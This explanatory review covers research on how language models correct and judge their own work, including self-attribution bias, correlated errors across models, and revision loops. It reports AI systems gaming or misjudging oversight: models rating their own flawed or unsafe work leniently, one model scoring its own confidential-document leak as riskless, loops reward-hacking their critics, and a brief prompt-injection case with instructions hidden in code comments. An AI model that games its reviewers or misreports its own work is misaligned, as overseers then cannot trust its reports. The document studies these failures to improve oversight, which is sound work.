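Stronger models make fewer errors, but the errors they do make could be harder to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and asked each to correct its own wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Errors detected | Corrected in one pass (95% interval) | Corrected within three rounds |
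|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% (6–35) | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% (20–34) | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% (22–37) | 60.8% |

Li calls it the accuracy-correction paradox when stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones, and suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding a problem rather than making an arithmetic mistake. The evidence from a single round of correction is weak because it rests on so few errors. DeepSeek-Chat corrected 5 of its 30 errors, and correcting 3 more would have brought its correction rate level with GPT-3.5's.

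The difference after three rounds is too large to be explained by the small sample. But each model was correcting its own set of failures, and the few problems DeepSeek-Chat got wrong were probably harder for any model, so the experiment cannot separate deeper errors from harder problems. The models also classified their own errors, and none of them was a leading model in 2026. Later work, including *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which omits the sample size, has still repeated the claim as established.

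The detection column also needs careful reading because Li tested detection only on wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%. Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it detected, presumably by solving some problems again. When the models received their own guesses about where the error was, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku corrected fewer errors, while DeepSeek-Chat went from 5 to 8. These results are consistent with those of Tyen and colleagues, who gave models the true error locations.

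Among newer models, a stronger model's errors are harder to correct on some tasks but not on all of them. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models without external feedback. According to their counts, the strongest, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, corrected about 9% of its errors on a set of hard reasoning problems with open answers, while the others corrected 14% to 24%. On multiple-choice problems from the same benchmark, it corrected 25%, near the top of the others' range of 11% to 27%. On logic puzzles, it made few errors and corrected all of them.

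### Repeating the original failure

Much of the work people give to AI systems has many acceptable answers, unlike maths problems, which have one. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer. The rules were explicit, and one banned copying from existing tests of this kind. Three of the models also judged the questions. When a question failed, the model that wrote it explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice and tried again.

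The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen because the models replaced only the questions that had failed. Retrying without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. Reasoning models improved no more than the others.

In 85% of the failed second attempts, the new question had the same type of fault as the old one. Most failures fell into a few common categories, so chance alone would have produced a match in about 75% of cases, around 11 points less. The judges also agreed only moderately with human graders. The experiment suggests that a model's explanation of a failure does little to prevent the next one, but not that models nearly always repeat the exact mistake.

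*From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) shows that a model can misdiagnose an error even after someone else has detected it. Qwen3-8B was told that its answer was wrong and had to choose one of five causes. It chose formatting in 96 of 100 first diagnoses, and in 58 cases it repeated the same formatting error until its attempts ran out. An overseer who read only the diagnoses would have looked for the fault in the wrong place. The model was small and worked under strict format rules, so the rate may not carry over to larger systems.

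### Which errors reach the overseer

Models correct themselves best when the task provides an easy way to check the answer. In the logic puzzles used by Stav and colleagues, a model must find a set of true and false values that satisfies a formula. Such a set is hard to find but easy to check, one clause at a time. Self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on these puzzles and turned right answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1% of them, compared with up to 13.25% of problems on the harder reasoning and knowledge tests. Within the reasoning benchmark, self-correction helped more on the types of problem that were easier to verify, although language models rated how verifiable each type was. An overseer of this kind of work can rerun the check and spend little time on the reasoning.

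Tests give software an external check, but they cover only what someone thought to test. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) reports that agents repaired every defect that the testing system detected. Defects that the tests missed never reached the repair stage. *ExecCritic* (2026) cites audits in which incorrect code changes passed their tests. Its own system uses independently generated tests and keeps them fixed while the generator revises the code. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that tests a model writes alongside its own code are less dependable because they can share the code's errors. Most remaining errors should therefore be in untested behaviour, or in requirements that were misread in the same way when the code and the tests were written. An overseer may find more of them by comparing the tests with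 the original request than by reading code that passes.

A model checking its own report, plan or summary usually has to supply the standard for what counts as an error. Finding errors is then the weakest part of the loop, and leniency towards its own work can weaken it further. The errors likely to remain are mistaken assumptions, misread instructions and correct passages that a revision made wrong. This is partly a prediction, because researchers have measured correction mostly on maths, code and short questions.

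The clinic's two documents differ in this way. Recalculating the cost of the letters would probably expose the wrong total of £350. The return rate of 15% would pass the same kind of check, because 144 divided by 960 is 15%. Counting the distinct patients in the table would reveal the error, but if a model has treated each row as one patient, nothing would prompt it to write that test.

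## Why models judge their own work more leniently

A model may approve a wrong figure in its own report because it doesn't know enough to see the error, in which case it needs external feedback or a more capable critic. It may also miss an error in its own report that it could catch in someone else's, and then it may only need to see the work in a different context.

### One error in two places

Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses these labels to show a model the same error in two ways. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as "The answer is 3" after a question about 1 + 1. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui writes the wrong answer into the model's own turn for the model to continue. The error is worded identically in both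 versions, so a model that corrects it in the user's message must know enough to correct it in its own turn.

Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

A correction counts only if the model reaches the right answer. On school maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 97.4% of the errors in the user's message and 65.5% of those in its own turn. Its blind spot, the relative drop between these two rates, was 1 − 65.5/97.4, or about 33%.

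The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that either had no reasoning mode or ran with it switched off. Tsui used trivial questions, school maths problems with an error inserted by GPT-4.1, and harder maths problems with real errors from model-written solutions. The table gives the average share of errors the 14 models corrected.

| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
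|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, which rarely shows an assistant making a mistake and then correcting it because people write and prefer polished answers. In five ordinary training datasets, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce corrections. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median numbers of such words were 30 and 170. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, although Qwen3 models, which had been through reasoning training, still showed one when their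 reasoning mode was switched off.

Tsui then trained a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. On school maths, the share of errors it corrected in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. But the share it corrected in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which accounts for a small part of the improvement in the ratio between the two.

The two versions also differ in what the model has to do next. A user's message calls for a reply, but an answer in the model's own turn can look finished, and in Tsui's example the model stops. Adding "Wait" makes it harder to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the error's position in the conversation.

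### Errors that models made themselves

The 64.5% average describes errors that Tsui inserted into the models' turns. On-policy errors, which a model makes itself, are a harder test because the model may lack the knowledge to answer correctly. Tsui collected wrong answers from three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

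Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the errors inserted in school maths when they were in the user's message, but only 6.4% of its own errors on ProcessBench. Some of the ProcessBench problems are much harder, but leaving out the two hardest sets raised the second figure only to 12.5%.

These results matter as much for oversight as the blind spot itself. A model can fail to use knowledge it has because of where an error appears, but these small models corrected at most about one in ten of their own errors when those errors were moved to the user's message. Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on the errors that the models knew enough to catch. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or something else may have kept them from using it. Larger models might correct more, but Tsui did not test them this way.

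### Rating finished work

The critic in a revision loop usually judges a finished draft instead of continuing it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues studied this situation in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, a model wrote a patch (a proposed change to a program) and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The researchers ran the program's tests to see which patches worked.

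The results below use AUROC to measure how well GPT-5 rates its own patches. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Where the model rates its patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a fresh context, with the patch in the user's message | 0.99 |
| In a later turn of the conversation in which it wrote the patch | 0.92 |
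| In the same turn in which it wrote the patch | 0.89 |

GPT-5 would put about 1 in 100 pairs of working and failing patches in the wrong order when rating them in a fresh context, and 11 in 100 when rating each patch in the turn that produced it. The increase came mostly from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones.

The effect also appeared in judgements about safety. In one setting, models followed instructions that the researchers had hidden in a program's comments and wrote insecure code. They were then five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared as their own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 after leaking the documents itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

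Telling a model who wrote the work made little difference. In a fresh context, Khullar and colleagues told the model that it had written the code, told it that another model had, or did not mention an author. A model's average ratings typically varied by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The bias appeared when the work's position in the conversation implied that the model had written it. Leaving the draft in place and adding "another model wrote this" is therefore unlikely to produce a stricter review. Labels may matter more for other kinds of judgement, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they bias model judges.

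Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before rating code for harm did not consistently reduce the bias either. This is compatible with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have almost no blind spot, because Tsui measured whether a model corrects an error while it is still writing. A model that does this well can still be lenient when it judges the finished result.

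The experiments used short tasks, and not every model showed the bias on every task. The size of the bias over hours of agent work is unknown. Developers have a financial reason to use the weaker arrangement, in which the model reviews its work in the same conversation, because it can reuse computation that a fresh context would have to repeat.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

Khullar and colleagues measured ratings, but a critic in a revision loop often has to find specific faults. Song used 150 planted errors to test whether a fresh session helps with that. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work, all in Korean, under four conditions.

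| Type of review | What the reviewer sees | F1 | p-value against a fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Only the work | 28.6% | n/a |
| Single self-review | The original conversation | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| Separate agent | The work and the original request | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Repeated self-review | The original conversation and the first review | 21.7% | 0.004 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two types of review were equally good. Only the repeated self-review was clearly worse than the review in a fresh session.

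The first version of the paper made the stronger claim that a fresh session beat all three alternatives, but it was based on only the first of three runs. The fresh session scored 37.2% in that run and 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. Song also found that, in one run of the single self-review, 92% of the reported findings appeared word for word in the script that created the results files. Song could not confirm that a model had written them, so excluded the run. Including it would have made the fresh session's advantage over a single self-review look significant.

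The remaining result, which is useful but narrow, is that a second review works better in a fresh session than in the original one. The comparison is imperfect because the fresh reviews were in English and the repeated ones were in Korean. The scoring software matched findings to Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some correct findings in English.

A fresh context clearly changed GPT-5's ratings but made little difference to the number of errors Claude found in a single review. One explanation is that the conversation affects how severely a model judges what it sees, while its knowledge determines what it notices. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) offers some support for this. Song measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of errors found in both by the number found in either. The overlap was 52% between two fresh sessions and 60% between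 a fresh session and a self-review, so a fresh session did not seem to direct the model towards different errors than self-review did.

### What a fresh context leaves in place

A fresh context removes the reasoning that led to a draft and any sign in the conversation that the model wrote it, but the model keeps the same knowledge and preferences.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models still favour their own errors when they judge in a fresh context with the author's identity hidden. Six small models answered questions about medical images, and then each judged wrong answers from all six. All six were more likely to accept their own errors, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was overall and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At the low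 end of that range, a model that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78% of its own.

Jin and colleagues also had the models answer the questions again without seeing their first answers. In 79% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the second attempt repeated the error or gave a compatible answer. A model that would make the same mistake again is less likely to reject it. These were small models working with medical images, so the figures may be lower for a leading model reviewing text.

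A model can also seem lenient towards its own work when its errors are just hard to spot. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own maths solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to spot.

A model may also judge its own work leniently because the same preferences shape both the work and the judgement. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favoured their own outputs even when grading against specific criteria, and that the bias was stronger when the judge recognised the output as its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, so excluding a judge's own work does not remove the bias.

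However, some of this apparent self-preference may come from uncertainty. A judge that cannot answer a question may prefer a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies with a baseline that accounts for how well the judge can handle the question. Uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. For work with a right answer, the judge's lack of knowledge is therefore probably a bigger problem than a preference for its own work.

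New information can help even if the model stays the same. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several advantages a verifier can have over a generator with the same parameters. The verifier can concentrate on one claim, compare several attempts that disagree, and look up a source or redo a calculation. In the clinic, a fresh session of the same model could probably find the error if asked to count the distinct patients in the table. A different model that only compared the report with the plan would probably miss it.

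### How far different models make the same errors

A different model is most useful as a critic if its errors differ from those of the model it reviews. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of 71 models on the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options.

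One study found that models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A judge that compares an answer with its own will mark a shared error as correct. The judges in the study also overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially related ones.

Two models may choose the same wrong answer more often than chance because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating how often other models chose the same wrong answer to each question. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more errors than expected. Pairs whose answers to open-ended questions differed more in meaning did not share fewer errors. A better predictor was how few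 repeated patterns a compression program found in common between two models' texts. The fifth of pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on errors as the fifth that differed least.

Other recent results point the same way:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
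- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A second model can still help when its errors overlap with the first model's, but the overlap limits how much. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as solvers and verifiers. They measured a verifier's benefit as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the share of all answers that were right. If a solver is right 70% of the time and 80% of the answers a verifier accepts are right, the gain is 10 percentage points.

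Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from a different family of models. The more a solver's answers resembled the verifier's own, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Reasoning training made models better at checking other families' answers but reduced the gain from checking their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have already done much of this checking while answering. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for older families.

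Song's follow-up used the 30 artefacts from the earlier experiment to measure what a second model adds. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85. The mixed pair would have found about 96 if the two models' misses had been independent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, with no significant difference, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company was no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

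A weaker reviewer can also do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then reviewed and rewrote them without running the code. The table gives the share of final programs that passed the tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
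| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts but made Claude's worse. Claude's drafts were already mostly right, so any revision risked introducing errors. Choosing a critic only because it is a different model from the one that wrote the draft would have lowered the pass rate by almost 9 points.

### Testing a critic on its own errors

Developers often test a critic on a fixed set of examples, such as code from other models or text with inserted errors. These tests can overstate how well the critic will judge its own work. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the patches appeared as its own earlier output. A test with those patches would have missed the drop that occurs when a model rates patches it wrote itself. On a fixed set of essays, seven of the ten models judged the text more harshly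 when it appeared to be theirs.

Inserted errors are also a problem because a model may know how to fix them. Qwen2.5-7B scored 89.5% on inserted errors and 6.4% on its own. The second set had harder problems, but the gap still shows how misleading such a test could be.

A more realistic test uses tasks with known answers. The developer runs the whole system on them, keeps the wrong outputs, and counts how many the critic approves. The critic should see the same conversation, plan and files as it would in ordinary use. For the clinic, the developer would prepare tables in which some patients have several appointments, then let the system write its own plans and reports. Changing a number in a finished report would be quicker, but a critic could catch every changed number and still approve every report that counted appointments as patients.

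## What repeated rounds do to quality and to the critic's score

Testing a critic on a system's own errors shows how well the critic judges a draft once. A revision loop uses the same critic several times, and in each round the generator may fix an error, introduce a new one, or find wording that raises the critic's score without improving the output. Over many rounds, the score can diverge from the output's quality.

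### How accuracy changes from round to round

Revision fixes some answers and breaks others, and the balance between the two determines both whether one round helps and where repeated rounds lead. That balance depends on the chance that a right answer stays right, which *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the confidence level (CL), and the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, which it calls the critique score (CS).

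Let Accₜ₋₁ be the share of answers that are right before round t. After the round, the right answers come from two groups. Some were right and stayed right (CL × Accₜ₋₁), and the others were wrong until the model fixed them (CS × (1 − Accₜ₋₁)). Adding the two gives:

Accₜ = CL × Accₜ₋₁ + CS × (1 − Accₜ₋₁)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and then revises its answers, keeping 95% of the right ones (CL = 0.95) and fixing 20% of the wrong ones (CS = 0.20). If 60 answers are right at first, 57 stay right and the model fixes 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so accuracy rises to 65%. If 90 are right at first, an average of 85.5 stay right and the model fixes 2 of the 10 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 87.5%.

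Accuracy stops moving when a round breaks as many answers as it fixes. To find that point, call it L and put it on both sides of the equation:

L = CL × L + CS × (1 − L), so L = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

In the example, L is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. With 80 right answers, each round breaks 4 and fixes 4. The total stays the same, but individual answers keep changing, so an overseer who samples the output after round 10 and again after round 11 could find different errors.

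Each round also multiplies the gap from L by CL − CS. Here that factor is 0.75, so each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap.

| Accuracy at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 71.6% | 75.3% | 80% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 85.6% | 84.2% | 82.4% | 80% |

The starting accuracy does not affect the limit. A loop that helps a weak first draft can therefore harm a strong one, even if the model is equally good at revising both.

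Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this equation and tested it on eight models and eight sets of questions. They measured CL and CS in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results. The models included GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, which are old by 2026 standards, and the revision prompt only repeated the question.

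The 2024 paper gives measured rates for the school maths problems in GSM8K. The last column below applies the formula to them.

| Model | Before revision | After one round | CL | CS | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 84.0% | 95.6% | 33.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% | 7.5% | 99% |

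Qwen2.5-72B fixed far fewer of its wrong answers than GPT-4 Turbo did, but it almost never changed a right one to a wrong one, so revision did not lower its accuracy.

Prompts that make a model better at correcting its wrong answers tend to make it worse at keeping its correct ones, and vice versa. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B to look for errors in its maths answers, the share of wrong answers it corrected (CS) rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but the share of correct answers it kept (CL) fell from 91.7% to 77.7%. These rates imply that accuracy over repeated rounds would level off at 68% instead of 84%.

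If CL were 1, accuracy would approach 100% for any CS above zero. This is why the early experiments that used an answer key to decide when to stop looked so good.

### What constant rates leave out

The equation treats CL and CS as constant, but some wrong answers are harder to fix than others. Suppose a model has 40 wrong answers, with a 40% chance of fixing each of 20 in each round and no chance of fixing the others. The first round fixes 8, which gives a CS of 0.20. The second round starts with 12 fixable answers and 20 unfixable ones, so CS falls to 0.15, and in the third it falls to 0.11. A forecast based on the first round would overestimate later improvement.

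The assumption that a model keeps fixing errors at the rate it achieved in one pass works tolerably for the two weaker of Li's three models but fails for the strongest, DeepSeek-Chat, which had only 30 errors to correct. At that rate, DeepSeek-Chat would have corrected 42% of its errors within three rounds, but it corrected 20%. GPT-3.5 corrected 68%, compared with a predicted 61%, and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 61%, compared with a predicted 64%. *MarkovScale* (2026) and *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) address the poor fit by giving every question its own pair of rates.

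The rates can also depend on what is in the model's context. Yang and colleagues gave each model only its latest answer, while many loops keep earlier drafts and critiques, which can influence the next revision. The equation also cannot represent a report that is partly right, or one that becomes clearer but less accurate.

Longer runs give mixed results. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy levelled off and that some models fixed one mistake in the first round and added another in the third. By contrast, *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that its method kept correcting wrong answers as the rounds went on and made few right answers wrong.

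In reasoning models, much of the revision happens within a single answer. Kang and colleagues found that usually fewer than 2% of checks turned a wrong answer into a right one. They tested eight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics sets: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, Olympiad Bench and Math500.

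The 2% understates CS because it is a share of all checks, including those that follow a right answer. If 70% of checks followed a right answer, for example, 2% of all checks would be about 7% of the checks that followed a wrong answer. Even so, the models used checks inefficiently, checking more on easy problems than on hard ones.

### How a loop optimises against its critic

Outside a benchmark, nobody knows the true accuracy after each round, so the loop relies on the critic's score instead. That score reflects both the draft's quality and the critic's errors. A revision can raise it by improving the draft or by exploiting one of those errors, and the generator receives the same positive feedback in both cases.

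Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure, or even while making that worse. It can happen within a single run, without any training or intention to deceive.

Suppose the clinic's critic marks reports out of 10 and gives credit for explaining the method. The report with the wrong return rate of 15% scores 7. The generator adds a paragraph about leaving out missed appointments, and the score rises to 9. The report still gives 15% when the right figure is 13%, and the new paragraph may make a reader less likely to check.

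Random errors in the score can have a similar effect, because a loop that keeps the version with the best score will tend to keep lucky ones. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested loops that rewrote a model's instructions for two classification tasks. When the loops scored each rewrite on 16 examples, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but accuracy on separate examples changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 examples, the reported gains were only 5.4 and 3.3 points, but accuracy on separate examples rose by 4.3 and 1.8 points. These averages come from four runs per condition, too few to rule out chance, though four further runs showed differences in the same direction.

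A critic's fixed preferences are easier to exploit than random errors because they recur in every round. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge that assessed explanations gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimising model rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a stock preamble full of those keywords, which broke no rule but added no substance. The same paper shows how a small test can make a judge look reliable. One judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories its developers had used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

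Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe the relation between accuracy and acceptance with a second equation. If Q is the share of drafts that are right, the share that the critic accepts is:

accepted = Q × (chance of accepting a right draft) + (1 − Q) × (chance of accepting a wrong draft)

If the critic is more likely to accept a right draft than a wrong one, and both chances stay the same, acceptance can rise only if accuracy rises. But if revision changes those chances, acceptance can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose 80 of 100 drafts are right, and the critic accepts 90% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones. It accepts 76 drafts (72 right and 4 wrong). A round of revision then makes five of the right drafts wrong and makes wrong drafts more persuasive, so that the critic now accepts half of them. On average it would accept 80 drafts (67.5 right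 and 12.5 wrong), four more than before, even though accuracy has fallen from 80% to 75%.

The mathematical arguments that Google DeepMind's agents rewrote until their reviewers could no longer see the flaw are an example of this second change.

### The essay experiment

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest test of whether this happens to prose, though the models it used are now obsolete. It started with 23 college application essays written by people. One model acted as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge gave written feedback and scores from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and the author rewrote the essay.

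The researchers also paid 23 people with humanities backgrounds to rate the essays using the same criteria. Three people rated each version, and nobody rated more than one version from the same run of the loop. Another copy of the judging model, called the offline judge, rated each version without seeing the earlier drafts or feedback.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones, so the model was able to score more realistically but did not do so inside the loop. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which the human raters also saw continuing improvement.

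Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. When both saw the same number, one or three, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Context length cannot explain this, because the unequal conditions included more text than the condition in which both saw one round.

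The researchers suggest that an author and judge with the same context misread the criteria in the same way, but the experiment does not establish this. Each condition had only 23 essays, so a gap that was not statistically significant may still be real. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but human ratings of its later drafts rose too, so repeated revision seems to have produced some real improvement.

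### Evidence from newer models

More recent experiments on long documents use stronger models, but mostly replace the human raters with other models. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each wrote and graded projects. The writer had to find data, analyse it with code and write a short paper. A separate program ran the code, and the grader then scored 26 items and commented on each. Every combination of writer and grader completed three runs, each with two revisions.

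The average score rose from 59% to 76%, with most of the gain coming from the first revision. Claude Opus 5.5's projects, which had less room to improve, gained only 3 points. A model that graded its own final project scored it about 9 points higher than the other models did.

Feedback was responsible for only part of the improvement. With Claude Haiku 4.5 excluded, writers that revised without feedback reached 74% when the other models graded them, compared with 78% for writers that received it. Some models improved considerably just from having more time to work on the project.

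The scores were also noisy. A grader that marked the same project three times gave scores almost 4 points apart on average, and about half of the changes between rounds were no larger than that. An overseer can therefore infer very little from a 3-point rise in one round.

The number of projects that ran from start to finish, a more objective measure, improved less. It rose from 107 to 116 of 147, almost the same final rate as without feedback. Results varied widely between writers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 11 to 20 working projects out of 21, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 17 to 12. In 44% of the final projects, the writer still named itself as a model from a different developer.

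Other evidence suggests that improvements can carry over to a different critic. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises research papers with the help of an AI reviewer. That reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each. A second AI reviewer, which had no part in the revisions, also scored the later versions higher. Some of the 1.16-point gain is probably luck, because it counts only the best revisions, but luck would not explain why the second reviewer's scores also rose.

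This might be because the reviser and the critic have similar preferences. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite 120 machine learning papers, changing the presentation but preserving the science. Five AI reviewers scored the results. Giving more emphasis to favourable comparisons raised the overall rating by up to 0.93 points, depending on the models involved. A stricter reviewing prompt lowered all the ratings by 1.36 points on average but did not make the reviewers consistently less sensitive to presentation.

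Rewriting did not reliably raise scores. When the models tried to improve all six aspects of presentation at once, Opus 4.8 made substantial gains and GPT-5.5 made almost none. The benefit shrank after the second pass, and showing the rewriter a review first did not consistently help. Low initial scores tended to rise and high ones tended to fall, which noisy scoring would produce even if rewriting had no effect.

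These results suggest that the steady divergence seen with GPT-3.5 is a poor guide to current models. Revision often improves their work, particularly in the first round or two, but a score from the critic that guided the revision is likely to overstate the improvement.

### Harm to qualities that nobody asked the loop to improve

A loop can also achieve its goal and damage something else. In a different 2024 paper, Alexander Pan (not Jane Pan) and colleagues reported an early example, in which a loop that rewrote tweets to attract more engagement also made them more toxic. The measurements came from simulated readers, so the size of the effect on real people is unknown.

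Software security is the most studied case. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) took ten C and Java programs that had passed security checks and asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times in succession, with each of four kinds of request. They checked the resulting 400 versions for vulnerabilities using analysis tools and manual review.

| Request | Vulnerabilities found | Of which critical |
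|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make the code more efficient | 124 | 37 |
| Improve the code (no details) | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. In one case, a request for efficiency led GPT-4o to remove the checks that kept a program within its allotted memory. By the seventh round it had written its own memory system, with several serious flaws.

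The paper's best-known figure, a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, appears in the abstract without a supporting calculation, so the counts above are better evidence. Those counts are also limited, because they come from one model and ten programs, and nobody reviewed the code between rounds. Longer and more complex programs had more vulnerabilities, and a human programmer who added ten rounds of features would probably have introduced some as well.

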